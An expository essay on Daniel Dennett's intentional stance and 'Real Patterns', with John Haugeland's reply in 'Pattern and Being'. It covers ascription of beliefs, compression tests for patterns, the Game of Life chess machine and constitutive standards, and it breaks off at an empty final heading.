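# John Haugeland and Daniel Dennett on the intentional stance, patterns and ascribing goals

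## How to ascribe beliefs and goals by the intentional stance, and what Haugeland accepted

The intentional stance is a strategy for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. Someone who adopts it works out which beliefs and desires the agent ought to have in its situation, and expects it to act on them. People use the strategy constantly on one another, often on animals, and sometimes on machines. Philosophers disagree about whether its success means that there are facts that make statements such as "the dog wants to go out" or "the chess program wants to save its rook" true, or only that such statements are a convenient way to talk.

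The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named this strategy the intentional stance. He argued that a thing really has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well. John Haugeland (1945–2010), an American philosopher who wrote on artificial intelligence and Martin Heidegger, agreed with much of this but came to think that good prediction is not enough. He held that ascribing a belief, desire or goal to a system is objective only if there are standards by which the ascription can fail.

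Dennett first set out the intentional stance in "Intentional Systems" (1971) and collected his early papers on it in *Brainstorms* (1978). Haugeland reviewed that book for the journal *Philosophy of Science* in "Daniel C. Dennett, Brainstorms" (1980). A year later he reprinted the 1971 paper in *Mind Design*, his anthology on the philosophy of artificial intelligence, according to the Dennett bibliography at Philosophie.ch. The two wrote an encyclopedia entry together in 1987. In 1991 Dennett published "Real Patterns", about the patterns in behaviour that we pick out when we ascribe beliefs and goals. Haugeland responded in 1993 with "Pattern and Being", in a volume of essays on Dennett edited by Bo Dahlbom. Despite their disagreement, he included another of Dennett's papers in *Mind Design II* in 1997.

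### Three ways to predict

Dennett explains the intentional stance by comparing it with two others. One is the physical stance. To predict what an alarm clock will do from this stance, one would find out what it is made of and what state it is in, then apply the laws of physics. This works for everything in principle, but the calculation soon becomes unmanageable, so people use physics mainly when something has gone wrong, as when a machine won't start because nobody plugged it in. The physical stance is also the only one from which one can foresee a breakdown.

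The design stance takes less work than the physical stance. One assumes that an alarm clock works as designed and predicts when it will ring from the position of the alarm hand, without needing to know whether it contains springs or silicon chips. The assumption can fail, for instance if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, an example from Dennett's *True Believers* (1981). One then needs physics to predict what the clock will do.

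The intentional stance saves still more work but also assumes more. Dennett's example in 1971 was a computer playing chess. The best programs had grown too complex for even their designers to predict by following the instructions. An opponent could still work out the best move from the rules, the position and the aim of checkmate, and expect the computer to make it. Such a prediction fails if the machine breaks down, or if it works perfectly but plays badly. People can switch between stances, and an opponent, a programmer and a repairman may each take a different one toward the same computer.

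Dennett also argues that a theorist who calls some event in a brain a message has assumed that something in there is clever enough to read it. He describes this assumption as a loan of intelligence. The theorist must then find a mechanism that does the reader's job without understanding anything. Intentional theory takes for granted the rationality that psychology ought to explain, so Dennett called it "vacuous as psychology", though he still thought it an excellent way to predict behavior.

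### The procedure

Suppose a mouse sees a cat at the hole on its left and cheese at the hole on its right. We all expect it to go right. To predict this by the intentional stance, a forecaster first decides to treat the mouse as rational. The forecaster then ascribes to it the beliefs it ought to have, given what it can see, and the desires it ought to have, given what a mouse needs. Here it believes that there is a cat to the left and cheese to the right, and it wants to eat and to avoid danger. The forecaster works out what the mouse should do given those beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do it. This reasoning also needs a conditional premise, that if a cat is waiting on one side, the mouse should avoid that side, and the mouse has to combine this with what it sees. The forecaster has therefore credited the mouse with following modus ponens, the rule that leads from *p* and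 "if *p* then *q*" to *q*, but need not imagine it reciting logic.

By 1981 Dennett had more detailed rules. He starts by ascribing to a system all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. This gives the system too many beliefs, since everyone forgets things, and no false ones. A false belief needs a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man might falsely believe there is a snake on a barstool because he correctly believes that he is in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away and that he seems to see a snake on it. For desires, Dennett starts with those that need no further reason, such as survival, food and comfort, and adds desires for whatever the system believes are the best means to them. Language makes much more specific desires possible. One could hardly ascribe a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette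 and half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy to a creature that had no way of ordering them.

Dennett admits that the procedure is circular. A man who stands under a tree shows that he believes it is raining only if he also wants to stay dry, and the evidence for what he wants depends in turn on what he believes. Three things constrain the ascriptions: the creature's needs, the regularities in its behavior, and the expectation that natural selection has designed it reasonably well. One starts by assuming that the creature is perfectly rational, then revises that assumption as needed. If a creature followed modus ponens on some subjects and not on others, one could replace the general rule with several narrow ones. After enough such revisions, prediction becomes so cumbersome that one has in effect adopted the design stance.

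Dennett shows what the strategy gains in his case against B. F. Skinner, the behaviourist psychologist, who hoped to predict animals' behaviour from stimuli and responses without mentioning beliefs. Dennett imagines a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose for food. If the bar were moved an inch further away, someone using a law about bodily movements would predict that the mouse would take four steps and jab at the air. Someone who thinks the mouse wants the food and believes the bar delivers it would expect a fifth step. Dennett reports no trial, but few people would expect the mouse to jab at the air.

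In 1971 Dennett drew a modest conclusion from such successes. He called anything whose behaviour the stance usefully predicts an intentional system, and left aside whether it really had beliefs. Ten years later he went further and claimed that if the stance yields many reliable predictions of a system's behaviour, the system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and there is nothing more to being one. On his view, anyone may decline to take the stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective matter.

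Robert Nozick, a philosopher at Harvard, had asked Dennett to imagine Martians who are such good physicists that they can compute human movements particle by particle and do not need to ascribe beliefs. Would people then be believers only to less capable observers? Dennett replied that the Martians could predict every finger movement a broker makes to order 500 shares of General Motors and still miss something. If they do not see that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market, they have overlooked what he already calls a real pattern.

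### The thermostat

If predictive success is all it takes to have beliefs, some unlikely objects have them. Dennett considers the lectern in his lecture room, which could be said to believe that it is at the centre of the civilised world and to want to remain there, so it stays put. He disqualifies it because this story gives the audience no predictive power that they lacked before. The thermostat is harder to dismiss, because one can correctly predict that it will turn off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough.

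Dennett writes that separating the systems that really have beliefs from those that people merely find it handy to treat that way would be "a Sisyphean labor", unless someone ended it "by fiat". He grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs but then reduces their content. The device has no concept of heat or of boilers, and if it is connected to other equipment, it will regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. The most one can say is that it believes some A is too F or too G.

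Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat so that it can see when occupants are shivering, infer from geography that Winnipeg is cold in December, and buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the machine suits fewer other jobs and its inner states fit fewer interpretations, until in practice only one interpretation remains. Dennett is then willing to say that it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in, though he doesn't say exactly where belief begins.

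Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who placed himself in Dennett's camp, wanted such a point, or at least a bottom to the scale. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) asked why anyone should explain behaviour by thoughts and wants when chemistry goes deeper and is more precise. His answer, the unity condition, is that intentional concepts are legitimate only when they unify otherwise disparate episodes. Suppose an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it picks up chemical C in the water. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so there is nothing left to explain by saying that the animal wants food. Another animal gets its food in many ways, prompted by many different sights and smells. These situations share only the fact that the animal can do something in each to get food, or at least that each seems to its senses like a situation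 where it can. Since one cannot describe this class of situations without mentioning food-getting, one may ascribe thoughts about getting food to the animal.

The same test helps to settle what to ascribe. A monkey that gives an alarm might want its companions to climb a tree or to believe that a leopard is near. To decide between these, Bennett would look for alarms in situations where climbing wouldn't help but knowing about the leopard would be useful in some other way.

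The thermostat fails this test, since one sentence about temperature and a switch covers everything it does. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replied that the condition cannot draw the line Bennett wants, because theorists will disagree about whether a concept is unifying or just inflated shorthand for a list of separate reflexes. He could find no level of flexibility at which the list becomes a real desire, only differences of degree, even among engineers, some of whom are "doltish and habit-bound". He did not object to the example of the food-seeking animal, but thought that his own two constraints, to assume rationality and to avoid inflated ascriptions, already covered it.

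That answer works well for the middle of the scale, but less well for the thermostat, which has a single reflex and no list to argue over. Bennett had already conceded that unity is a matter of degree, but added that things can still fall below the bottom of the scale. Dennett can reply that the stance does work on a thermostat, a little, and he dislikes boundaries set by decree. He also introduces the thermostat's half-dozen beliefs with the words "going along with the gag", so it is hard to believe that much in his theory depends on keeping them.

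### The joint entry of 1987

Haugeland's choices as an editor show that he thought Dennett worth reading, but not how far he agreed with him. Better evidence is *Intentionality*, the entry Dennett and Haugeland (1987) wrote for the *Oxford Companion to the Mind*. Intentionality, they explain, is aboutness. A belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The relation between a belief and its object is peculiar because the object need not exist, as with beliefs about Poseidon, and because it matters how one specifies the object. A man may hope that Jones will marry his sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will, even if Jones is the Mad Strangler.

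The philosopher W. V. O. Quine concluded that science should do without such statements because ordinary logic handles them badly. Dennett and Haugeland disagree. They write that theories avoiding all talk of meaning have failed to explain the intelligent activities of people and animals, and that the banned vocabulary tends to return, for instance when a "stimulus" turns out to be a perceived stimulus. In the approach they find most promising, mental states are representations, but they have no original meaning from which sentences and maps derive theirs.

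By 1987 Dennett and Haugeland agreed that we cannot do without ascribing beliefs, that a materialist must accommodate this, and that no special mental ingredient is the source of all meaning. They still called intentionality an unsolved problem. The shared part of the text does not mention the three stances and gives no test of which things have beliefs.

A longer version continues in the first person singular and refers to "this introductory talk", so Dennett presumably wrote the continuation alone. It describes a vending machine that was built to accept American quarters and is then moved to Panama, where it accepts a local coin it cannot distinguish from a quarter. Which coins it accepts by mistake now depends on what its new owners use it for. Dennett holds that the same is true of human minds and that there is no deeper fact about what their states mean. He lists Haugeland among the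 philosophers who agree with him, but this is weaker evidence of Haugeland's view than a text both men signed.

### Why rationality comes first

Both men also held that one can ascribe beliefs only against a background of rationality. In "Pattern and Being" Haugeland treats rationality as the standard that these ascriptions must meet. Dennett argued in 1971 that one cannot predict what a mouse will do from its belief that there is a cat to the left, unless one supposes that it also believes what follows from this. Otherwise the mouse might do something utterly stupid, and the ascription rules out no behaviour.

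In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, an essay in Dahlbom's volume, Fodor and Lepore thought this too strong. Suppose creatures who believe *p* and "if *p* then *q*" also believe *q* only 87 percent of the time. Ascribing beliefs to them would still have some predictive value. The link between belief and good inference would then be another regularity for psychologists to measure, rather than a precondition for ascribing beliefs.

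In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) asks how anyone could arrive at the 87 percent. He imagines a true-or-false questionnaire of 999 pages. In 13 percent of the relevant cases, people tick "true" for *p* and for "if *p* then *q*", but "false" for *q*. Before concluding that they had reasoned badly, one would ask whether they had understood the sentences. If they stood by their answers, that would be the best possible evidence that they had not. But then they never held the first two beliefs, and the case drops out of the count. To find out whether someone holds one belief, one must already have ascribed many others that fit with it.

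Fodor and Lepore might look for the beliefs inside the head, as sentences in a language of thought. Dennett answers that someone would have to translate those sentences and show that they are stored as beliefs, not just as memorised strings, and that both tasks again require the assumption of rationality. He also doesn't expect psychological laws that link one belief to another to help. "Whoever believes that five is greater than three believes that three is less than five" sounds like a law only because nobody would ascribe one belief to a person without the other. A law that didn't just reflect how we ascribe beliefs would have to be something like "whoever wants to go to Paris prefers candy to flowers as a Valentine's present", and Dennett had never seen a plausible example.

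The reply succeeds against the idea of counting beliefs one at a time, but it does not show that people always draw the inference, and Dennett never thought they did. An interpreter who has found a person sensible on a thousand matters can reasonably conclude that he made a mistake on the next one. The figure of 87 percent could be right, as long as whoever computed it had relied on a great deal of good reasoning elsewhere. It is unclear how much is enough. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay he wrote in the early 1980s, wanted to keep the notion of an intentional system and drop what he called Dennett's "unfortunate infatuation with idealized rationality". The reply to Fodor and Lepore does not require idealized rationality.

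If Jones seems to believe *p* but misses its important consequences, Dennett advises ascribing to him a belief in some other proposition that comes closer to what he can actually do. This creates a difficulty, because an interpreter who may always change the belief to save the believer's rationality will seldom have to admit a mistake. The only check is that the interpreter must still be able to predict what Jones does next after each change.

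## Testing whether the pattern is there: Dennett's "Real Patterns"

An interpreter who keeps correctly predicting what Jones will do has presumably noticed something about Jones, but philosophers disagreed about what. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) wanted a position between treating beliefs as things in the head, which brain science would one day find, and treating them as fictions, however useful. Many assumed these were the only options, and he complained that this meant beliefs had to be "vindicated along with the viruses or banished along with the banshees".

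Dennett had long compared beliefs to centres of gravity. An object's centre of gravity is the point at which one can treat its whole weight as acting. It need not lie within the object's material, and in a ring it lies in the hole. Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are only useful simplifications, while Fred Dretske objected that they are perfectly real. Dennett answers that anyone can define an abstract point, and gives as an example the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. That point exists in whatever sense centres of gravity do, but nobody has any use for it. He thinks centres of gravity deserve to count as real because they help people describe real forces, and he defends beliefs in the same way.

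He calls this "mild realism" and compares it with four other views. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them, written in a language of thought. Donald Davidson thought beliefs were as real as temperatures and could be described in more than one way, just as temperatures can be reported on more than one scale. Dennett thought they were patterns in behaviour that people can see from the intentional stance. Richard Rorty thought the pattern was only in the eyes of the beholders. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a much better pattern, after which people would stop thinking that beliefs exist.

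Dennett points out, against Rorty, that astrologers also see elaborate patterns in events, but people have got rich only by selling those patterns, not by betting on them.

### The compression test

Dennett begins with six frames printed by a computer, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Every row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which makes five black bars. The program then adds random noise, more in some frames than in others. One frame has so much noise that nobody can see the bars. Dennett thinks that an indiscernible pattern is close to a contradiction, though one might say that the bars are still there, since the same program produced them.

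Dennett defines "discernible" without relying on anyone's eyesight by using the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness. Someone sending a frame to a friend can always send the bit map, which lists every dot as black or white and takes 900 bits. The frame has a pattern if some shorter message would let the friend rebuild it exactly, and otherwise it is random. A pattern is real if a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

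The code has to work for any possible frame, so one can't just name the frames A to F and send a single letter. There are 2^900 possible frames, and names for all of them would have to be as long as the bit maps.

Dennett gives no bit counts for his frames, but one can calculate them with a formula from information theory. Suppose the noise flips each dot with probability p. A friend who knows about the bars still has to learn which dots to flip, and the most efficient code for this takes about 900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log2 p − (1−p) log2(1−p). A simpler method is to list the position of each flipped dot, which takes 10 bits per dot because 9 bits can distinguish only 512 of the 900 positions.

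| Noise | Dots flipped | Bits to list their positions | Bits with the most efficient code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

The message must also describe the bars. If that takes 50 bits, the whole message for a frame with 25 percent noise is about 780 bits long. This is shorter than the 900-bit bit map, so by Dennett's test the bars are really there. With 50 percent noise, the message is longer than the bit map, so by the same test there are no bars, whatever the program was written to print.

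Dennett illustrates his descriptions with a list of exceptions ("dots 57, 88, . . ."). Such a list is short for a nearly clean frame, but at 25 percent noise it is two and a half times as long as the bit map. A better method encodes the dots two at a time, using 0 if both fit the bars, 10 if only the first does, 110 if only the second does, and 111 if neither does. Most pairs fit, so most need only one bit, and the frame takes about 760 bits plus the description of the bars. Someone who knew only the first method would wrongly conclude that the frame had no pattern.

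The answer also depends on how much data there is. If describing the bars takes 50 bits, a 900-dot frame stops being compressible at about 36 percent noise. At 40 percent, the frame would need more than 1,700 dots before a description that mentions the bars was shorter than a list of every dot.

Whether anyone notices a pattern is a separate matter. Hexadecimal notation groups a frame's dots in fours, which don't line up with the bars, so most people would see no pattern in a noisy frame written that way. Expert chess players can recall a position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse when the pieces are placed at random. Creatures with other senses or interests might easily see patterns that people miss, and Dennett holds that these patterns "would be there all along".

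People often don't need an exact copy of a frame. They may want to know only that it shows bars with 25 percent noise, or just that it shows bars. *Computational Mechanics*, a 1999 paper on patterns in physics, credits Dennett as the first, to its authors' knowledge, to centre an account of patterns on predictors that tolerate error.

This tolerance allows two people to find different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones bets on the next dot by assuming that the bars will continue, and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, and uses a more complicated rule that is wrong only 5 percent of the time. Brown says that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance, and Jones replies that he would be broke if it were.

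The formula could determine whether Brown or Jones has the shorter description. If Jones is wrong 25 percent of the time, his errors take 730 bits to record and Brown's take 258, so Brown's description is shorter unless his rule takes about 470 bits more to state than Jones's. But Dennett only requires a pattern's description to be shorter than the bit map, not shorter than the descriptions of rival patterns. Jones's rule is also quicker to use, so he can place more bets.

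### A chess player made of cells

Dots on a page don't do anything, so Dennett turns next to the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. At every tick, each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell will be on. Otherwise it will be off. Anyone who applies this rule to every cell can predict the whole future of the grid without error.

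Some groups of cells behave like objects. Three cells in a row become three in a column, then a row again. A group of five called a glider changes shape and reappears after four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. Another group, called an eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. No cell moves, yet people who play with the grid talk of gliders moving and make predictions about them. These predictions have to be qualified with "usually", because stray debris can break a glider.

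One can build a working computer from such parts. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the game, estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing a universal computer would need about 10^13 cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the machine would fill a screen three kilometres across. Dennett imagines such a machine playing chess against itself.

There are now three ways to predict what it will do. From the physical stance, one applies the rule to every cell, following trillions of them through hundreds of thousands of ticks. From the design stance, one follows gliders and eaters or, better, the symbols and states of the computer they make up. From the intentional stance, one works out White's best move and expects a stream of gliders that represents that move. This takes only a moment's thought, but it is as risky as it is with an ordinary chess computer.

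Nothing in this world is hidden, and its physics can be stated in a few sentences. Yet someone who knew only the physics could miss that chess is being played, just as Nozick's Martians missed the pattern in the broker's order.

Fodor could accept all this and still insist that something definite in the brain must underlie beliefs. He thought the brain contains clean sentences that slips and distractions blur in behaviour, just as the program that printed the frames first made perfect bars and then spoiled them. Dennett shows that bars can arise another way. He scatters black dots around five evenly spaced centres, so that they thin out gradually on either side. Then he repeatedly picks a vertical strip of three dots at random and gives all three the colour of the majority. After many rounds the frame shows bars with fairly sharp edges, though no step drew an edge.

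Dennett and Churchland suspect that beliefs look sharp for a similar reason. Brain activity is complicated and graded, but people report it in words, which are separate and definite. Dennett claims only to have shown that Fodor's theory goes beyond the evidence, not to have refuted it.

### Brown, Jones and Ella

If there is no clean original behind someone's behaviour, it may be impossible to say which part of the behaviour is noise. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones have each worked out what Ella believes and wants. Their interpretations mostly agree, and both predict her behaviour well. But Brown's implies that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones's implies that she will not.

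Suppose she does. Dennett denies that Brown has then won, though it looks that way. Jones always expected to be wrong sometimes, and he attributes this mistake to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. Each has won some of these disagreements over the years, and there may be no order in the results that either man could use to improve his interpretation.

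Dennett grants that a close look at Ella's last moments would favour Brown, and that enough detail might have let someone predict her death much earlier. But anyone who studied her that closely would have dropped to the design or physical stance. Brown and Jones had both chosen to ignore such details to make quick, practical predictions. If the brain held sentences of the kind Fodor described, someone could in principle read them and find out who was right. Without them, Dennett says, both patterns are equally real and "nothing deeper would settle the issue".

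Dennett doesn't think that every interpretation is as good as any other. If Jones insisted that Ella had thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, and then needed another odd story to explain why she thought so, everyone could see that his account had failed. Jones must also admit that he was wrong about what Ella would do, but it remains open whether the rest of what he ascribed to her was wrong too. Dennett gives no real case of two such interpretations remaining equally good for long, and more evidence would often favour one of them. He claims only that it need not always do so.

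Dennett agrees with Haugeland that Davidson is more of a realist than he is, and this is how he explains the difference. He and Davidson both accepted Quine's thesis that two translations of a language can fit everything its speakers say and do, with no further fact to show which is correct. Davidson thought this harmless, since water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and at 0 degrees Celsius, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal. But people who use different thermometers expect the same weather, whereas Brown and Jones expect different things of Ella. Dennett concludes that Davidson overlooked the possibility that the same data could contain two conflicting patterns. The observer then chooses between them on practical grounds, though both patterns must still pass the test.

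### Is compression the right test?

Much of the later debate appears in *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature*, a 2026 volume. Dennett planned to write a short response to each chapter but died first, according to *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), a University of Arizona interview with Tyler Millhouse, one of the editors. Any replies must therefore come from others or from Dennett's earlier work.

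In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, his chapter for the volume, McAllister (2026) objects that one can split any set of data into any pattern one likes plus a remainder. Scientists routinely do this, as when oceanographers trace one pattern in the height of the sea to the Earth's rotation, another to uneven gravity, and many smaller ones to tides, winds and currents. They use as evidence in one study what they treat as noise in another. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

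He also argues that we cannot use compression to distinguish a pattern with a cause from a bogus one. Suppose some cause produces pattern P, and P gives the shortest description of the data. One could then change the other causes until a bogus pattern Q gave a shorter one, even though the cause of P still worked as before.

Splitting data into a pattern and a list of corrections seldom makes the description shorter, though it can always be done. An arbitrary arrangement of 900 black and white dots will match about half the dots in a frame, so the list of corrections alone is as long as the bit map. Fewer than one in 500 of all possible frames can be shortened by as much as 10 bits, because there are too few short descriptions. If Q does shorten the new data, the new causes have put some order there, and it is no longer clear why Q should be called bogus. Dennett also never said that each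 real pattern would have its own cause, and his blurred dots turned into bars without one.

Others have tried to tighten the test. According to McAllister, James Ladyman and Don Ross added in 2007 that a real pattern must not be predictable from another, more economical one. McAllister objects that this leaves at most one real pattern in any set of data. It would also rule out Dennett's verdict on Ella, except perhaps where the two interpretations tied exactly. Suñé and Martínez (2021), in *Real Patterns and Indispensability*, propose a simpler criterion based on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data given some other information. Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, thinks that critics who invent perverse patterns ask too much of the bare definition of a pattern, because it should not decide which particular examples matter.

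Information theory shows that data are compressible if and only if they contain a pattern. Dennett also assumes that a high-level description, such as a list of what someone believes, is a compressed version of the detailed facts. Millhouse (2021), in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns*, argues that the practice of data scientists complicates this assumption and undermines the usual case for real patterns. One might doubt the assumption because, in the chess machine example, the prediction that White will take the queen is useful but not enough to reconstruct the ten trillion cells of the bit map.

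In a second paper, *Really Real Patterns* (2021), Millhouse looks instead at how complex an interpretation a pattern requires. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, he proposes that the more complex the interpretation, the less real the pattern is likely to be. As an example of a spurious pattern, he cites researchers who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives. They did this to warn neuroscientists against reading too much into their data.

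Applied to the chess machine, this proposal sensibly places the chess in the grid if one fixed rule matches gliders to moves, but in the rules if the interpreter has to invent a new one after every move. *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024) likewise treats the compressibility of the map from small-scale to large-scale states as an objective feature of the map, but uses it to distinguish two kinds of emergence and does not dismiss either as unreal.

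Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, raises an older difficulty, which is that Dennett never says how patterns of belief depend on what happens in the body, whereas physicists can say exactly how a centre of gravity depends on physical forces. If beliefs and bodily events are systematically connected, Engel argues, there should be laws that connect them, and Dennett's position moves towards Fodor's or Churchland's. If they are not, it looks like a coincidence that beliefs predict anything. Engel also doubts that Dennett has justified calling beliefs causes. Dennett's answer, in a footnote to the 1991 paper, is that a "Free Lunch" sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and that what people take the sign to mean predicts this better than its colour or lettering does. He says that anyone who finds a pattern of this kind has already found a causal power.

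The chess machine is a partial answer to Engel's objection. Its builders could explain step by step how the cells carry out the program, so there is no coincidence, even though countless other arrangements of cells could produce the same move. Nobody can yet give such an explanation for Ella.

Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, asks what it adds to call a pattern real, since a scientist who uses the pattern without the label does the same work. He thinks the question can be answered mathematically in physics. Physicists can derive the equations for a fluid from the motions of its atoms, and then nothing is left to explain about how the fluid relates to the atoms. He is more tentative about the mind, where no one has such a derivation and theories rely much more on ordinary language.

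Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, suggests a check that does not require a derivation. Real things usually show up in several kinds of data, whereas gliders show up in only one, the state of the cells. Some physicists accepted atoms only after unrelated experiments gave the same figure for how many there are in a given amount of matter. An interpreter of Ella could do something similar by comparing what she says with what she buys and whom she phones. If Brown's account worked for all of these and Jones's only for her conversation, Brown would have a better claim to have found what Ella believes.

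Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, asks how people find such patterns. No program can calculate the shortest possible description of any given data, so brains can't be doing that either. He proposes that they look for a model that keeps down the sum of its own length and the bits needed to correct its errors, which can be calculated or at least approximated. He illustrates this with the string 0110111001101110. A model that repeats 01 eight times takes 2 bits and makes 10 errors, for a total of 12. One that repeats 01101111 twice takes 8 bits and makes 2 errors, for a total of 10. Copying out the string takes 16 bits. The second model has the lowest total of the three, but Gładziejewski does not mention that repeating 01101110 twice would reproduce the string exactly with 8 bits.

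If we treat shorter descriptions as more probable, choosing the model with the lowest total description length means choosing the most probable model given the data. This connects Dennett's test with theories on which the brain constantly predicts sensory input and corrects its model when the predictions are wrong. On Gładziejewski's account, people come to see a world of objects and persons because their brains have extracted real patterns from what they sense.

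## Asking what could show an ascription wrong: Haugeland's "Pattern and Being"

The compression test can show that there is order in Ella's behaviour, but not that the order has anything to do with beliefs, because a shorter description of her movements might not mention beliefs. In "Pattern and Being", Haugeland asks what else is needed before a claim that Ella believes something could be wrong. He answers that there must be standards that anything has to meet to count as a belief, and he begins with two complaints about "Real Patterns".

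### Two complaints

Dennett had asked when the elements of a pattern are real and not merely apparent. In his printed frames the elements are the dots, and nobody doubts that the dots are real. But he went on to defend the reality of the bars. Haugeland complains that Dennett moves back and forth between the question about the dots and the question about the bars. This matters because a belief might be like either one. If it is like a dot, it was there before the pattern and Fodor can look for it in the head, but if it is like a bar, it exists only as part of the pattern.

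The second complaint is that Dennett uses two definitions of a pattern. Under the definition Haugeland calls operational, a pattern is something a recognizer could recognize, so patterns depend on recognizers' particular senses and interests. Under the one he calls mathematical, a pattern is an arrangement of elements that allows a shorter description, independently of any recognizer. Haugeland is surprised that Dennett sees no tension between them. He also expects merging them to cause trouble. If the patterns we recognize must also be arrangements of elements, it seems that we would have to recognize the elements first. But people can recognize a friend's face across a street without being able to describe the nose.

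### Recognition that can be mistaken

Haugeland's own account starts from the difference between recognizing something and merely responding to it. A porch light with a motion sensor comes on when a burglar walks past, but also when a cat does. We could say it responds to burglars, to movement or to changes in infrared light, and nothing in the device determines which description is right. So it makes little sense to say that the light was wrong about the cat, though the owner may be annoyed, only because they wanted a burglar detector.

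Recognition has a definite object and can be wrong about it. Haugeland thinks these two features depend on each other, since nobody can get a thing wrong unless there is some particular thing to get right. *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* quotes his passage on this and then gives the example of a man searching the Arizona desert for a scorpion. He sees what looks like one under a rock and swings his net. If he has caught a dead leaf, he has made a mistake, which the porch light could not do.

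Recognition is therefore empty if the recognizer's say-so is enough to make it correct. An online reading group on the essay, which Streetlight (2016) opened in *Reading for Feburary*, gave a good example of this. Someone plans a whole game of chess and then declares that whenever the phone rings, the phone has made the next move. A doorbell would do just as well, and nothing the phone did could count against the claim. Haugeland says that recognition has to be "beholden" to its object, yet its criteria of correctness are "induced from above", meaning that they come from the larger pattern to which the object belongs.

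Dennett could also deny that the phone plays chess, since treating it as a chess player doesn't help anyone predict when it will ring. He and Haugeland disagree about cases where prediction succeeds.

### What makes a bottle top a rook

Chess shows how a larger pattern can supply the criteria. Suppose a traveller watches two people push bottle tops and coins around a grid scratched in the dirt, and decides that they are playing chess and that the bottle top in the corner is a rook. The bottle top is a rook if it starts in a corner, moves any number of free squares along a row or column, captures what it lands on, and can castle with the king, whatever its shape or material. A carved wooden tower on a mantelpiece does none of these things, so it is only an ornament.

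Then the bottle top moves three squares diagonally. The traveller might have mistaken a bishop that had ended up in the corner for a rook. Or the piece might have moved along a row that looked like a diagonal from where the traveller was standing. Perhaps the player made an illegal move, and the opponent will probably object and the player will put the piece back. If none of these explanations fits and the bottle tops keep making illegal moves, the two people are not playing chess and the bottle top was never a rook.

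In each case the rest of the game shows that the traveller is wrong, but only because the traveller holds on to the rule about rooks. Someone who changed the rule after every surprise ("this rook can also move diagonally") could never be wrong, but would no longer be saying anything about a rook.

Haugeland calls such rules constitutive standards. Rooks exist only within chess, so the rules don't describe objects that one could have picked out beforehand. The rules also don't govern anything until something on a board plays the part of a rook. Pierre-Normand, the most active member of Streetlight's group, concludes that neither level is more basic than the other. Haugeland differs here from Dennett, in whose frames the dots come first and the bars are made from them.

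### Taking a stand

Dennett had described a stance as a strategy that people adopt when it is useful. Haugeland thinks a stance involves more, and writes that adopting one "is taking a stand". People who adopt a stance must be able to tell whether objects meet its standards, and must be resolved not to tolerate failures. When an object fails, they look for what went wrong and try to fix it, and if they can't, they give up the stance.

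Pierre-Normand illustrates this with the planets. Uranus did not quite follow the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and worked out where another planet would have to be to explain the difference, and astronomers then found Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, but in that case astronomers had to give up Newton's theory. They had no rule for knowing in advance which outcome to expect.

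For beliefs and desires, the standard is rationality. Suppose an interpreter says that Ella believes the shop is closed, and she then sets off for it with an empty shopping bag. The interpreter now has to explain why she is going. Perhaps she plans to meet someone outside the shop, or has forgotten what day it is. These explanations are acceptable because they make her behaviour reasonable. If none of them holds up, the interpreter has to withdraw the claim about her belief. If ascriptions to Ella kept failing in this way, whatever the interpreter tried, we would have to stop treating her as someone with beliefs.

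Much of this resembles Dennett's procedure, except that Dennett's interpreter could keep replacing one ascribed belief with another as long as the next prediction came true. Haugeland's interpreter is committed to giving up at some point, though Haugeland doesn't say when.

The difference shows in the case of Ella's suicide, which Brown predicted and Jones did not. Dennett lets Jones dismiss his failure as noise. On Haugeland's account, Jones seems obliged to explain what she did in a way that makes sense given the other beliefs and desires he ascribed to her. If he can't, he has to take some of them back. Jones may find a good explanation, so Brown isn't guaranteed to win, but predicting most of her other decisions correctly isn't enough to defend Jones's ascriptions.

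### Everyday and constitutive skills

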